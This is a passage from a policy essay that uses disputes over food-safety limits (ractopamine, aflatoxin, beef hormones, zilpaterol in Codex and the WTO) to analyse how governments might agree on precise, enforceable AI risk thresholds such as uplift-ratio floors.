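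JECFA concluded that its limits were still safe for muscle, liver, kidney and fat. For kidney, this depends on how many of the breakdown products the Chinese laboratories had already counted. The heavy kidney diet comes to 61 micrograms under JECFA's cautious assumption and about 48 under its less cautious one. There was no agreed figure for how much lung people eat, but at 300 grams a day, estimated intake exceeded the ceiling in two of the three studies. JECFA said that lung might need separate measures.

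National limits can also be looser than those of Codex. The US rule, *Ractopamine* (2019) in the Code of Federal Regulations, allows 50 micrograms per kilogram in pork muscle, five times the Codex limit of 10, and 150 in pork liver, where Codex allows 40. But the US acceptable intake, 1.25 micrograms per kilogram of body weight, is only 25% higher than JECFA's. Most of the gap must therefore come from later steps, such as how regulators estimate residues and diets, so two governments could nearly agree about a drug's toxicity and still set very different limits.

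### What a stricter number buys: aflatoxin

Aflatoxins are poisons that molds produce on nuts, grain and dried fruit, and they can cause liver cancer. Because they damage DNA, experts assume that even a small dose carries some risk, so JECFA has not set an acceptable daily intake. JECFA was able to set one for ractopamine because it concluded that the benign tumors seen in rodents appear only above a certain dose. Codex treats aflatoxins as contaminants and sets maximum levels for them in some foods. Without a safe dose to start from, regulators have to decide how much risk to accept and how much food to reject.

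In the late 1990s, the EU decided on aflatoxin limits stricter than the international ones. In *Saving Two in a Billion* (2001), the World Bank economists Tsunehiro Otsuki, John Wilson and Mirvat Sewadeh estimated how this would affect trade. They used data on trade between 15 European and 9 African countries from 1989 to 1998, when European countries still had different limits. They estimated the reduction in trade caused by stricter limits, using a model that also accounted for factors such as the size of each economy and the distance between countries.

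Compared with an international standard, the EU limits would cut African exports of cereals, dried fruit and nuts to Europe by an estimated 64 percent, or $670 million a year. They would prevent about 1.4 deaths a year per billion people. For the EU's population at the time, about 375 million, that is roughly one death avoided every two years, at a cost of about $1.3 billion in lost exports. The true economic loss would be smaller, since exporters could sell some of the food elsewhere.

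Later research disputes the trade estimate. In *Does European Aflatoxin Regulation Hurt Groundnut Exporters from Africa?* (2012), Bo Xiong and John Beghin found no evidence that African exports of groundnuts (peanuts) fell significantly after the EU harmonized and tightened its limits in 2002. They concluded that domestic supply problems held exporters back more than limited access to the European market did.

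For groundnuts, the later study is more convincing because it uses trade data from after the limits changed, while the World Bank economists had to forecast that trade. But it does not cover cereals or dried fruit, so it doesn't show that the whole $670 million estimate was wrong. It also doesn't change the estimate of deaths avoided. If the stricter limits had little effect on trade, they cost much less per death avoided than the first study suggested, even though their health benefit was tiny.

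The benefit would be larger in some other populations. JECFA estimated that aflatoxin is about 30 times as potent in causing liver cancer in people who carry hepatitis B as in those who do not. By that estimate, the same cut in exposure would prevent about six times as many cancers per person in a country where 25 percent of people are carriers as in one where 1 percent are. So two governments could agree on the science and still have good reasons to want different limits.

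### Which steps transfer to AI

AI governance could use the same division of labor between experts and governments. An international panel could report how often a model completes a dangerous task, under what conditions and with what uncertainty. Governments would then decide how much risk to accept. Behrens and Özcan found in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* that government agencies commonly define acceptable risk in the nuclear, food, pharmaceutical and aviation industries, and companies must show they meet the standard. In AI, developers still largely decide what risk is acceptable.

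Like JECFA, such a panel would have the weakness of depending on companies for much of its evidence. AI evaluators don't yet have an equivalent of the good laboratory practice that JECFA can rely on, so the panel would need to repeat some of the developers' tests itself.

Regulators could also apply safety margins to AI, but only for some quantities. They can divide a dose by 50, but dividing the 32 steps of the simulated network attack by 50 would be meaningless, because the steps are not equally difficult and nobody knows how harm rises with each one. A margin makes more sense for the resources in a test. If regulators expect criminals to use 100 million tokens on an attack, testers could give the model a billion. Regulators could also restrict a model before it reaches the dangerous level, to allow for gains in ability after release.

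EFSA's criticism of JECFA also applies to AI capability thresholds. A safety margin can cover some uncertainty around a measurement, but it cannot replace a missing measurement. If experts have no idea how much a model helps an attacker, they will find a factor of 10 as hard to justify as a factor of 100.

Governments could also define a standard attacker by specifying the skills, budget and number of attempts they assume, just as JECFA's standard diet includes 300 grams of muscle and 50 grams of kidney. The figures would be rough at first, but a government that disagreed could challenge a particular assumption, as China did with organ meats, and the experts could recalculate.

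The dose-response curve, which describes how an effect grows with the dose, has so far not transferred to AI. Researchers could give volunteers five doses of ractopamine and monitor their hearts, but they cannot release five increasingly capable models and count the attacks. They can measure success in simulations, or give people different models and compare how well they perform a harmless version of a dangerous task. These experiments measure ability or uplift, so someone still has to estimate how much real harm would follow. A pig's kidney does not adapt to a residue limit, but attackers learn and defenders improve their systems, so that estimate would also change over time.

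For most AI dangers, negotiators cannot calculate a threshold from a no-effect dose. Their position is closer to that of the regulators who set aflatoxin limits, except that those regulators had an estimate of how many cancers a given exposure would cause.

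## When countries reject the agreed number: hormones and ractopamine

Codex limits are voluntary, but since 1995 a country that sets a stricter limit may have to defend it at the World Trade Organization (WTO). Drugs that make cattle and pigs grow faster have caused some of the worst disputes. Experts recommended limits for several of these drugs and a majority of governments adopted them, but the EU and others kept their bans.

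### How a voluntary standard gained legal weight

The *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures* (SPS Agreement) took effect when the WTO began work on January 1, 1995, and binds all WTO members. It covers rules that protect people, animals and plants from hazards such as pests, diseases and contaminated food. Each government decides how much protection it wants, but it must have scientific grounds for its rules and may not use them as disguised trade barriers.

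Suppose Codex allows 10 micrograms of a drug per kilogram of beef. An importing country can do one of the following:

- Adopt the limit of 10. The WTO then presumes that the rule is lawful.
- Set a stricter limit, or a ban, on the basis of a risk assessment. The rule must not restrict trade more than the country's chosen level of protection requires.
- Restrict the beef provisionally if the scientific evidence is insufficient. The country must then look for the missing evidence and review its rule within a reasonable time.

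An exporting country can demand an explanation for a stricter rule. If it isn't satisfied with the answer, it can bring a dispute before a WTO panel, which should consult scientists on technical questions.

The agreement defines food safety measures by the risks that food poses to people or animals in the importing country. A government that objects to how foreign farmers treat their pigs can't defend a residue limit on that ground, so it has a reason to look for a health argument instead.

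### Beef hormones: from principle to retaliation

Farmers give cattle growth hormones so that the animals gain weight faster on less feed. European consumers turned against the practice around 1980, after reports of a synthetic hormone in Italian baby food made with veal. The European Community, which later became part of the EU, banned hormonal growth promoters in 1988. The ban also covered imported meat, as a minister confirmed in the UK Parliament (Hansard, 1995).

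Codex governments first voted on limits for four of the hormones in July 1991 and rejected them by 27 votes to 12. According to the Codex Alimentarius Commission (1991), the European countries that opposed the limits objected "in principle" to setting them for substances they had banned as growth promoters. They did not dispute JECFA's safety evaluation. Finland, Norway and Sweden had similar bans but voted for the limits because they accepted the evaluation.

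The commission voted again in July 1995, six months after the SPS Agreement took effect, this time on five hormones. JECFA had not re-evaluated the original four, but a Codex limit could now help an exporting country win a trade dispute. The EU asked to postpone the decision until after a scientific conference it was organizing, and lost by 28 votes to 31. Finland, Norway and Sweden supported the delay. Finland and Sweden may have changed position because they had just joined the EU, but Norway had not joined.

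The United States then asked for a secret ballot, and the limits passed by 33 votes to 29, with 7 abstentions. According to the Codex Alimentarius Commission's record, the European Community's observer complained about the secrecy and warned that the Community might rethink its participation in Codex. Several EU countries immediately distanced themselves from that threat.

The United States and Canada challenged the ban at the WTO, and both won. The panel's report on the American complaint, the WTO's *EC Measures Concerning Meat and Meat Products (Hormones)* (1997), appeared that August. In January 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body narrowed the ruling. It held that countries do not have to match Codex standards, that the complaining country must first make a case against a stricter rule, and that the panel had been wrong to treat the ban as a disguised trade restriction. But the EU still lost,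 because it had no risk assessment specifically on hormone residues in meat from treated cattle.

One of the scientists advising the panel had estimated that, of the roughly 110,000 breast cancers that a million women would develop, one might come from eating hormone-treated meat. The Appellate Body gave this estimate little weight because he had not based it on studies of hormone residues in meat. Even if everyone had accepted the figure, governments could still have disagreed about whether one additional cancer per million women was too many.

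The EU kept the ban. In July 1999, WTO arbitrators allowed the United States to retaliate against $116.8 million of European trade a year, and Canada against C$11.3 million. They had asked for $202 million and C$75 million. The United States imposed tariffs of 100 percent on products such as Roquefort cheese and truffles. The American sum came to roughly 31 cents a year per EU resident. The tariffs hurt particular producers badly, but they were too small to make European governments drop a popular ban.

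In 2003 the EU revised the ban. The new version prohibited estradiol permanently, on the ground that it can cause cancer, and five other hormones provisionally while the EU looked for more evidence. In 2008 the Appellate Body said it could not determine whether the revised ban complied with WTO rules.

The parties then settled for a quota. Under a 2009 agreement, the United States gradually withdrew its tariffs, and the EU let in a fixed amount of high-quality beef from untreated cattle duty-free. The quota started at 20,000 tonnes a year and later rose to 45,000. Canada made a similar deal in 2011. Australia, Uruguay and other exporters took a growing share of the quota, so in 2019 the EU agreed to reserve up to 35,000 tonnes of it for American beef, phased in over seven years and still limited to beef that met the European rule.

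### Ractopamine: five years at the last step

In 1996, the EU banned beta-agonists, the class of drugs that includes ractopamine. Its stated reasons were that farmers were using these drugs illegally and that improper use could endanger people's health. The ban came before the United States approved ractopamine in 1999 and before JECFA recommended limits for it in 2004.

The American Institute in Taiwan's *EU Opposition to Maximum Residue Levels (MRLs) for Ractopamine in Codex* (2012) uses official records to trace how the EU's argument changed as the limits moved through Codex. At a committee meeting in 2007, the EU said it could not support the limits because its own law did not allow beta-agonists for growth promotion. The committee sent the limits on for adoption anyway, noting that the objection was not scientific. By 2010 the EU was also citing unanswered safety questions. It relied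 on EFSA's 2009 report, which had rejected the six-volunteer study used to set the acceptable intake, and on China's new data on residues in organ meats.

The American Institute in Taiwan, which represents the US government, treats the EU's new argument as an excuse, but the US wanted the limits. Still, the EU's motives don't make EFSA's criticism of the study wrong.

JECFA reviewed ractopamine in 2004, 2006 and 2010, and kept its recommended limits. The chairperson of Codex also convened a group of 11 members, including the EU, China and the United States, to look for a compromise, but they didn't find one. At the 2011 session, delegates debated whether to vote on the limits. They first voted on how to decide that question, then decided by secret ballot not to vote on the limits, according to the official record reproduced by the University of Reading (2011). Some delegations would have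 accepted the limits but thought that forcing a vote would damage Codex.

In July 2012, Ghana called for a vote on the ractopamine limits and the EU asked for a secret ballot, the same procedure that European officials had condemned in 1995. According to USDA's *Delegate's Report, 35th Session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2012), delegates agreed to a secret ballot by 92 votes to 41, agreed to hold the vote by 68 to 64, and adopted the limits by 69 to 67. WHO reported seven abstentions in the final vote.

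The result depended on each country having one vote. In 2011 the EU had cast 27 votes, one for each member state. If it cast all 27 against the limits in 2012, countries outside the EU favored them by 69 to 40. But China had pointed out in 2011 that it and the EU produced about 70 percent of the world's pork and ate more than 70 percent of it. A majority of countries had therefore set a standard for pork against the wishes of the governments whose people ate most of it.

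The EU did not change its law. The European Commission's *Statement by the EU on ractopamine* (2012), issued the day after the vote, said there were too few data to propose limits and that health risks could not be ruled out. In October, EU agriculture ministers also cited animal health and welfare. A draft from the Council of the European Union called these "ethical concerns," but the version published by the pig industry site 3tres3 left out the word "ethical."

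Alemanno and Capodieci (2012), in *Testing the Limits of Global Food Governance*, predicted that the vote would probably lead the WTO to rule against countries that ban ractopamine. They also asked whether a standard that passed so narrowly could carry the same weight as one adopted by consensus. More than a decade later, no WTO panel had ruled on a ractopamine ban. The hormones dispute may have discouraged exporting countries from bringing a case, since winning it had not opened the market.

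The new limits had some effect. Taiwan began to accept beef with ractopamine residues within weeks of the vote, and pork from January 2021. But large American meat companies, including Tyson and JBS USA, decided in 2019 to stop accepting pigs fed the drug so they could sell to China.

### Zilpaterol: agreement on the science, but not on the limits

In 2012 the EU and others opposed even asking JECFA to evaluate zilpaterol, a related drug for cattle. They argued that the review would waste time and money because the EU would block any resulting limits. The United States replied that governments should not judge a drug before its scientific assessment. The commission followed its usual practice and sent zilpaterol to JECFA.

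JECFA recommended limits of 0.5 micrograms per kilogram in muscle, 3.3 in kidney and 3.5 in liver. At the 2022 session, governments voted to advance these limits but refused to fast-track their final adoption (University of Reading, 2022). They considered the limits again in November 2023.

By then delegates agreed almost unanimously that JECFA's assessment was sound, according to Leprêtre (2024). Thailand and some others wanted the assessment to cover more organs, but they did not dispute the results for muscle, liver and kidney. The UK proposed a footnote saying that countries should trade meat produced with zilpaterol only by mutual agreement. Some delegates thought this could bring consensus, while others feared it would create "second class standards." The proposal failed, and the zilpaterol limits passed by 88 votes to 49.

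| Year | Drugs | For | Against | Abstained | Share in favor, excluding abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | Four hormones | 12 | 27 | 9 | 31% |
| 1995 | Five hormones | 33 | 29 | 7 | 53% |
| 2012 | Ractopamine | 69 | 67 | 7 | 51% |
| 2023 | Zilpaterol | 88 | 49 | 11 | 64% |

The main opponents kept their positions even though the majority was wider and there was little dispute about the science. The EU said it would not accept meat from animals given growth promoters such as zilpaterol, and the UK noted that its law prohibited zilpaterol. *Codex adopts standards on E. coli, remote audits and growth promoter* (Food Safety News, 2023) reports that China called the vote a second "failure of Codex." Jukes wrote in *Maximum residue limits for zilpaterol adopted by Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2023) that the vote ended the debate unless new data appeared. That is true within Codex,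 but the vote did not open the markets that were closed to this meat.

A broader trade deal has not required the EU to accept the drugs either. In June 2026, EU governments gave final approval to a tariff agreement with the United States. Its main terms are a 15 percent levy on most EU exports and no tariffs on American industrial goods, according to The Straits Times' *EU-US trade deal to take effect before Trump deadline* (2026). Separate EU laws ban growth promoters, and changing tariffs does not repeal them.

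### What the governments disagreed about

Governments can reject a limit because they doubt the evidence or because they accept it but want less risk. They may also care about something other than safety, or deny that the body setting the limit has the right to decide. All four reasons played a part in the disputes over growth promoters, to different degrees.

| Disagreement about | Hormones | Ractopamine | Zilpaterol |
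|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Little in 1991, more after the WTO rulings | The small human study and residues in organ meats | Very little, apart from organs JECFA had not covered |
| Acceptable risk | Whether to accept a tiny cancer risk for cheaper beef | Whether to allow a drug when experts cannot rule out harm | Minor |
| Matters other than safety | Consumer distrust, farm interests | Animal welfare, consumer distrust, farm interests | Opposition to growth promoters in general |
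| Who may decide | The WTO or the EU | A majority of countries or the main producers and consumers | A majority of countries or each importer |

The influence of farm interests is the hardest to judge, because governments seldom admit to it. European and Chinese farmers are not allowed to use ractopamine, so they would face cheaper competition if their governments allowed imports of pork from treated pigs. The limits were a win for exporters in the United States, Brazil and Canada, as Food Safety News' *Codex Adopts Ractopamine Limits for Beef and Pork* observed. But protecting farmers is unlikely to fully explain the European bans, because they also denied European farmers a way to cut costs.

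A large, well-run study that found no harm from residues at the proposed limit might have changed China's position on ractopamine, since China said in 2011 that it could consider the limits once experts had fully addressed the safety of organ meats. Such a study would probably not have changed the EU's position on any of the three, because the EU opposed growth promoters whether or not the residues were safe.

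### Can science settle the number?

The exporting countries argued that the experts Codex consulted had repeatedly found the residues safe. If governments could still block a limit because of consumer distrust, any country could protect its farmers by citing public concern. Poorer countries would lose the most, because many cannot afford their own risk assessments and use Codex limits to decide which imports to accept, as the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) pointed out in 2011. In the zilpaterol debate, several developing countries that did not permit the drug said they wanted a limit so they could check imported meat.

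The United States also stressed that no government would have to let its farmers use ractopamine. An adopted limit would only allow a country to accept imports with confidence.

The objecting countries replied that toxicologists can estimate the effect of a residue but have no special authority to say whether people should accept it. A small risk to consumers may be worth taking for a medicine that cures sick animals. But a growth promoter mainly makes meat cheaper, and a government may reasonably decide that this does not justify even a remote risk to its citizens. Many people also object to giving healthy animals drugs only to make them grow. US Food and Drug Administration records contained more reports of adverse effects in pigs for ractopamine than for any other animal drug, although the agency said that such reports do not prove the drug was the cause.

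An adopted limit could also constrain the objecting countries more than the United States suggested. They could still ban the drug on their own farms, but under the SPS Agreement they might have to defend an import ban with a risk assessment.

The exporters had the better argument about whether zilpaterol residues were safe at the proposed limits. Their argument about ractopamine was weaker because EFSA had found a gap in the evidence. The objectors were right that residue studies can't show how much risk a society should accept, but they weakened their case by presenting a decision about values as a dispute over data. They had a reason to do this, because under the SPS Agreement a government can defend a stricter limit with a study of heart rates but not with its citizens' dislike of giving drugs to pigs.

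In 1995 Codex adopted principles meant to separate health questions from other considerations. If members agree on the health protection needed but differ on other considerations, they may decline to accept a standard without blocking it. The EU opposed these principles, and the option to decline has not prevented later disputes. A country that declines a Codex standard can still face a complaint at the WTO.

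### Warning signs

A narrow vote is the most visible sign that the losing side will not feel bound by a limit, especially if that side includes the countries whose cooperation matters most. A wide vote is less reassuring than it looks, as zilpaterol showed. Negotiators should look at which countries voted against a limit as well as how many.

Repeated expert reviews that change nobody's position are another sign that a dispute is no longer mainly about toxicology. The clearest example is bovine somatotropin, a hormone that makes cows give more milk. In 1995 the Codex commission voted 33 to 31 to postpone a decision on it. Opponents later raised animal welfare and the risk of antibiotic resistance, and Codex asked JECFA for another review. DairyReporter's *Consensus not reached by Codex on rBST standard* (2015) reported that the commission still could not agree after the third assessment.

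Negotiators should also notice when a country changes its reason for objecting but not its conclusion. There can be good grounds for this, such as new data, but it is more suspicious when the new reason appears just after others have rejected the old one, as with the EU and ractopamine. Opposing even the start of a review, as the EU did with zilpaterol, is a clearer sign that a country's objection doesn't depend on the evidence.

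Before a vote, governments can check for these problems by asking each country to state in writing what evidence would lead it to accept the limit. Experts can carry out any study a country names. If a country can't name one, the negotiators need to discuss risk, values or authority, and another expert report will probably only delay them.

### How far the parallel with AI goes

Exporters wanted a Codex limit because it helps a product enter markets, while the strictest governments resisted it. An AI tripwire restrains a product, so the strictest governments would want one, and the countries with the most to gain from AI would be more likely to resist.

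Refusal also has different consequences for AI. When the EU rejected the hormone limits, exporters lost sales, but nobody outside the EU faced a greater health risk. If a country refuses to restrict an AI model that can attack power grids, people everywhere may be exposed. An AI agreement can therefore tolerate stricter countries much more easily than looser ones. If it sets a common minimum, only countries below that minimum should have to justify themselves, whereas the SPS Agreement puts pressure on countries that go further than the international standard.

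The hormone quota would also be hard to copy for AI. American ranchers could raise some cattle without hormones and ship only that beef to Europe. A developer could offer a restricted version of a model in one country, but this works only while the developer controls access. Once anyone can download the unrestricted version, a country can do little to keep it out.

The different kinds of disagreement are still likely to appear. Suppose countries A and B negotiate a tripwire based on the simulated network attack. B first objects that the test is unrealistic. After laboratories in both countries improve it and get the same results, B says that its own companies need the model to find software flaws. When A offers to exempt them, B says that no foreign body should decide which models its citizens may use. B may be right on each point, but A would be making a mistake if it responded to the last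 one with more tests.

A majority vote would be even less useful for AI than it was for ractopamine. Developers in the United States and China produce most of the notable AI models, so a threshold adopted over both countries' objections would restrain few of the most capable ones. Negotiators need both governments to accept the threshold, and they are more likely to get an honest answer if a government can openly object to the cost or the loss of control without having to dispute the test.

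## Choosing how precise the agreement should be

Governments that can't agree on a number can still sign something vaguer. Almost any government could sign a text that forbids "unacceptably dangerous" AI models, because each would decide for itself which models those are. A text that names a test and a score is harder to evade, but some governments will refuse it because they can see what they would lose by signing. Negotiators therefore have to decide how many signatures they would give up for a more precise text.

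### Wording, measurement and consequence

An agreement can be exact in one respect and loose in another. California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk with exact figures but provides no method for measuring whether a model could do that much harm. A compute threshold can be measured exactly, but the consequences of crossing it differ between countries. A treaty clause such as "no party shall release a model that gives terrorists substantial help" would be exact only about the consequence, a ban on release.

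Researchers who compare treaties have often looked only at the wording. Gastinger and Schmidtke (2023) define imprecision as language that deliberately leaves wide room for interpretation after an agreement takes effect. They compiled a dictionary of vague terms and count a sentence as vague if it contains one. A sentence like "Parties shall ban any model with an uplift ratio of 2 or more" would probably not count as vague, but two laboratories could get different ratios for the same model by using different tasks and volunteers.

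Negotiators have more options if they decide how precise the test should be separately from how precise its consequences should be. A government that would never promise a ban may accept an exact test if it only has to inform other governments of a positive result. The chemical negotiators made a similar trade when they fixed the hazard classes and left most consequences open.

### Rules, standards and soft law

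A speed limit of 50 kilometers per hour is what lawyers call a rule, because drivers know what it requires before they set out. A duty to drive "at a reasonable speed" is a standard, because a judge decides what was reasonable later, when ruling on whether a particular driver broke it. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) argues that rules usually cost more to write, while standards cost more to interpret and apply. People are also more likely to comply with a law if they can find out cheaply what it requires.

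This argument for a rule is weaker for AI than for driving. Millions of drivers use a speed limit, so the effort of setting a clear one is soon justified, but only a handful of developers train the most capable models. A better reason to prefer a rule is that it sets the threshold before release. If a panel decides only after release that a downloadable model gives attackers "substantial" help, nobody can recall the copies.

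*General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) distinguishes how detailed a law is from when someone supplies the detail. Governments could therefore sign a general duty and let a technical body set the test and the threshold score before the next generation of models arrives. Developers would then face a precise rule even though the treaty was loose. But governments would have to trust the technical body with a decision they had been unable to make themselves.

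Precise wording also does not make an agreement binding. In *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, Abbott and Snidal (2000) describe "hard" law as a combination of precise terms, binding obligations and a third party with authority over them, but emphasize that governments often prefer to weaken one or more of these. Hard law makes a promise more credible, as Ku and Diehl (2009) note in their summary of Abbott and Snidal's argument in *International Law*, but every form of law has drawbacks.

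Soft rules can later gain legal force. Shaffer and Pollack show in *Hard v. Soft Law* that hard and soft rules often work against each other. The food limits may be an example, since voluntary Codex limits became much more contentious once the WTO gave them legal weight. Governments might hesitate to agree to even a voluntary AI threshold if they expect a trade or security treaty to refer to it later.

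Countries may write a vague agreement even when they intend to keep it. In *Explaining Away the Human Rights Dummy*, Koremenos (2012) asked why human rights agreements are less precise than others and more often include reservations, which exempt a country from part of a treaty. Koremenos considers the possibility that countries want to cooperate but disagree about which version of the agreement to adopt, because each distributes the benefits and burdens differently. This is an alternative to the cynical explanation that governments never meant to keep these agreements. Her book on treaty design, *The Continent of International Law* (2016), attributes both features to the problem countries are trying to solve and the number of countries involved.

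### Why high compliance can mislead

Governments keep most of their international agreements, but Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argue in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* that governments mostly sign agreements that are easy to keep. They compare such governments to a school orchestra that rehearses less but makes no more mistakes, because it has switched to easier music. The paper was a reply to some scholars who had concluded from the high rate of compliance that enforcement matters little.

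The depth of an agreement can be measured by how far it makes countries depart from what they would have done without it. Deeper agreements bring larger benefits, but they also make cheating more tempting. In one example, two countries each start with tariffs of 100 percent and agree to cut them. If the agreed cut is 5 percent, each can deter the other from cheating by threatening to suspend cooperation for two periods. Larger cuts need longer punishments, and even a threat to end cooperation forever cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent. The exact figures depend on the example's assumptions, but the general point also applies to AI, where a strict threshold needs stronger enforcement than a lenient one.

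### Five countries and one model

A simple model shows how precision, membership and depth interact. Suppose five countries, V, W, X, Y and Z, measure the danger of an AI model by its uplift ratio:

uplift ratio = success rate at a harmful task with the model ÷ success rate with other tools

Without an agreement, countries V and W would restrict a model at a ratio of 1.5, X at 2, Y at 3 and Z at 4. They are negotiating a common floor, which would oblige every party to restrict a model at or above an agreed ratio, so a lower ratio means a stricter floor. Each country signs only if the agreed ratio is at least as high as its own trigger, because a lower one would make it act earlier than it wants to.

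A new AI model has a true ratio of 2.5. The countries share one test, whose errors are normally distributed with a standard error of 0.5.

| Country | Own trigger | Chance that it acts on its own | Signs a vague clause | Signs a floor at 2 | Signs a floor at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 1.5 | 98% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| W | 1.5 | 98% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| X | 2 | 84% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Y | 3 | 16% | Yes | No | Yes |
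| Z | 4 | 0.1% | Yes | No | Yes |

All five countries would sign a vague clause against models that give "substantial" uplift, but each would take "substantial" to mean its own trigger. V, W and X would usually act, while Y and Z usually would not. Without an agreed score, nobody could show that Y or Z had broken a promise.

A floor at 2 is clearer, but only V, W and X sign it. The test misses the model whenever the measured ratio falls below 2, which happens about 16 percent of the time:

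P(measured ratio < 2) = P(*Z* < (2 − 2.5) ÷ 0.5) = P(*Z* < −1) ≈ 0.16

(*Z* in this formula is a standard normal variable, not the country.) V and W would still act in most of those cases, because the result would usually be above 1.5.

All five governments sign a floor at 4, but it has almost no effect on this model, because the measured ratio would reach 4 only about once in 740 tests. A result below 4 is correct, since the true ratio is below 4, but the agreement doesn't cover a model that three of the five governments consider dangerous.

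On average, about three countries act under each of these agreements, and about three would act without one. No other floor would do better, because a country that signs only floors at or above its own trigger is promising what it would have done anyway. In Downs and colleagues' terms, the agreement has zero depth, however precise its number is.

Such a floor still has some value, because a later government in country X could not raise its trigger to 3 without breaking a public promise. But preventing countries from relaxing their rules achieves less than making Y or Z stricter.

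### What could make the floor change behavior

Shared evidence would help even the three countries that already want to act. If V, W and X each run their own test, with independent errors, the chance that all three act is only about 80 percent. If they average their results, the standard error falls from 0.5 to about 0.29, and the chance that a floor at 2 misses the model falls from 16 to about 4 percent. Averaging reduces random error but does not correct a flaw in a task that all three laboratories share.

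A more realistic test might also persuade country Y to act at a ratio of 2 instead of 3, if Y is waiting because it thinks the current test exaggerates how much a model helps real attackers. More testing won't change Y's threshold if the reason is that Y accepts more risk than its neighbors do.

Market access could lead a country to sign even if the evidence has not persuaded it. Suppose V, W and X admit AI services only from countries that apply the floor at 2, and this access is worth $500 million a year each to Y and Z. Acting at a ratio of 2 would cost Y $300 million a year in lost business and Z $900 million, so Y would sign but Z would not.

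Exclusion works only if the countries imposing it have the stronger position. American tariffs did not end the European hormone ban. If Y and Z were home to the leading developers, V, W and X might lose more by shutting out those developers' models than Y and Z would lose in sales.

Reciprocity might be more promising for countries that compete with each other. Country Y may wait until 3 only because it fears losing customers to Z, and Z may fear the same about Y. Each might then agree to act at 2 if the other did. V, W and X can't offer them that bargain, because they would restrict the model anyway. A deal between the two most reluctant countries could therefore achieve more than a floor signed by the three willing ones, but it would need the most enforcement, since each would gain by cheating.

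The countries could also accept different obligations. Gilligan (2004) shows in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* that adding reluctant members does not always make an agreement shallower, despite the common belief that it does. It has this effect when every member must have the same policy. In his example, eleven countries, ranked by how much they want to cooperate, vote on a single policy. If all eleven join, they adopt the policy that the sixth prefers. If only the five keenest join, they adopt the stricter policy that the third prefers. When members can commit to different levels, adding a reluctant country no longer weakens what the others promise. The Kyoto Protocol, for example, set different emission targets for different members.

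If each of the five countries lowered its own trigger by a quarter in return for the others doing the same, Country Y's trigger would fall from 3 to 2.25, and its chance of acting on the model would rise from 16 to 69 percent. Country Z's chance would rise from almost nothing to 16 percent. On average, 3.8 countries would act instead of 3, even though countries with different triggers would have made different promises.

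Two features of AI weaken this solution. First, the test is so noisy that V and W, which would now act at a ratio of 1.125, would restrict a useless model (with a true ratio of 1) about 40 percent of the time. They would do better to offer something else in return for the stricter promises. Second, a single country that lets a dangerous model become downloadable can undo much of what the other four achieve, whereas Gilligan's argument applies best to problems like pollution, where every reduction helps.

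### When the number stops tracking the harm

A precise threshold can lose its value even when countries follow it exactly, as has begun to happen with compute thresholds. The uplift ratio has a less obvious weakness, because it compares a model with the other tools people have, and those tools improve too.

Suppose in 2026 people succeed at a harmful task 10 percent of the time with existing tools and 25 percent with a new model. The ratio is 2.5, so a floor at 2 applies. By 2030, older models have become freely available, and people succeed 40 percent of the time without the newest model and 72 percent with it. The ratio is 1.8, so the floor no longer applies. But the 2030 model adds 32 percentage points to the success rate, while the 2026 model added 15.

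A success rate can't exceed 100 percent, so the ratio can't exceed 1 divided by the success rate with other tools. Once that rate passes 25 percent, no model can reach a ratio of 4, so no test could trigger a treaty floor set at 4.

Developers could also influence the result. If a high ratio led to restrictions, a developer would have a reason to recruit experienced volunteers, who do well without the model, or to give the comparison group unusually good tools. Either choice would lower the measured ratio without making the model safer.

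Negotiators could reduce these problems by comparing every new model with the tools available in a fixed year, and by adding a second trigger based on the success rate itself. But a fixed comparison would eventually cover almost every new model, including some that add little to what people can already do. Precise wording goes out of date sooner than a vague phrase like "substantial help", which can apply to any future technology, so a precise agreement needs a way to change.

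### Exits and expiry dates

Most international agreements give countries some way to adjust or leave. Koremenos (2016), in *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, found that 19 percent of the agreements in her sample had an escape clause and 70 percent had a withdrawal provision. Only about 6 percent had no escape clause, no withdrawal provision, and no limit on their duration.

A limited duration is especially useful when countries don't know who will benefit from an agreement. Koremenos (2001), in *Loosening the Ties that Bind*, models an agreement that members can renegotiate once they have learned how it divides the gains. For example, the 1962 International Coffee Agreement set export quotas. South American producers wanted to lock in their large share of the market, while African producers expected theirs to grow. Both could accept a quota with an expiry date. Koremenos (2005), in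 *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, predicts that countries will use limited durations more when they face greater uncertainty or are more risk-averse, and less when such provisions are more burdensome.

An AI threshold fits this description well, because no government knows whose companies it will affect most in three years. Country Y might accept a ratio of 2 for two years even if it would refuse the same ratio in a permanent treaty.

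Opt-outs could help in a similar way if using them carries a suitable penalty. According to *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (2001), the penalty for using an escape clause should be high enough to prevent constant use but low enough that countries don't abandon the agreement instead. The country accepts the penalty voluntarily, and an international institution verifies that it has done so. For AI, the penalty could include publishing the test result and the reasons for not acting.

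Opting out of an AI threshold can be harder to reverse than suspending a tariff cut, which a country can restore a year later. If a country opts out and lets a developer publish a model's weights, rejoining the agreement won't undo the release. The agreement should therefore let countries opt out of restrictions on access through a developer's own service, which the developer can tighten later, but not out of restrictions on releasing downloadable models.

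### Comparing five designs

The table applies five possible designs to the five countries, without any of the extra incentives described above.

| Design | Who would probably sign | What happens to a model with a ratio of 2.5 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague red line | All five | V, W and X usually act | Nobody can prove a violation |
| Graded bands, with boundaries at 1.5, 2, 3 and 4 | All five | The test puts it in the right band 68% of the time, and each country decides what to do | No shared action |
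| Common floor at 2 | V, W and X | The three usually act | Y and Z stay outside |
| Floor at 2 with opt-outs | Possibly all five | V, W and X usually act, while Y and Z act or pay the price of opting out | Depends on the price |
| Duty to consult after a positive test | Probably all five | All five discuss the evidence, and V, W and X usually act | Y and Z can still do nothing |

The duty to consult can have a much lower trigger than a restriction, even though it looks weak. If countries had to consult at a measured ratio of 1.5, they would miss this model only 2 percent of the time. They would also hold meetings about roughly 16 percent of useless models, but a few unnecessary meetings do less harm than mistakenly banning a developer's product. Countries Y and Z would see evidence they might otherwise have ignored, and would have to tell the others why they weren't acting.

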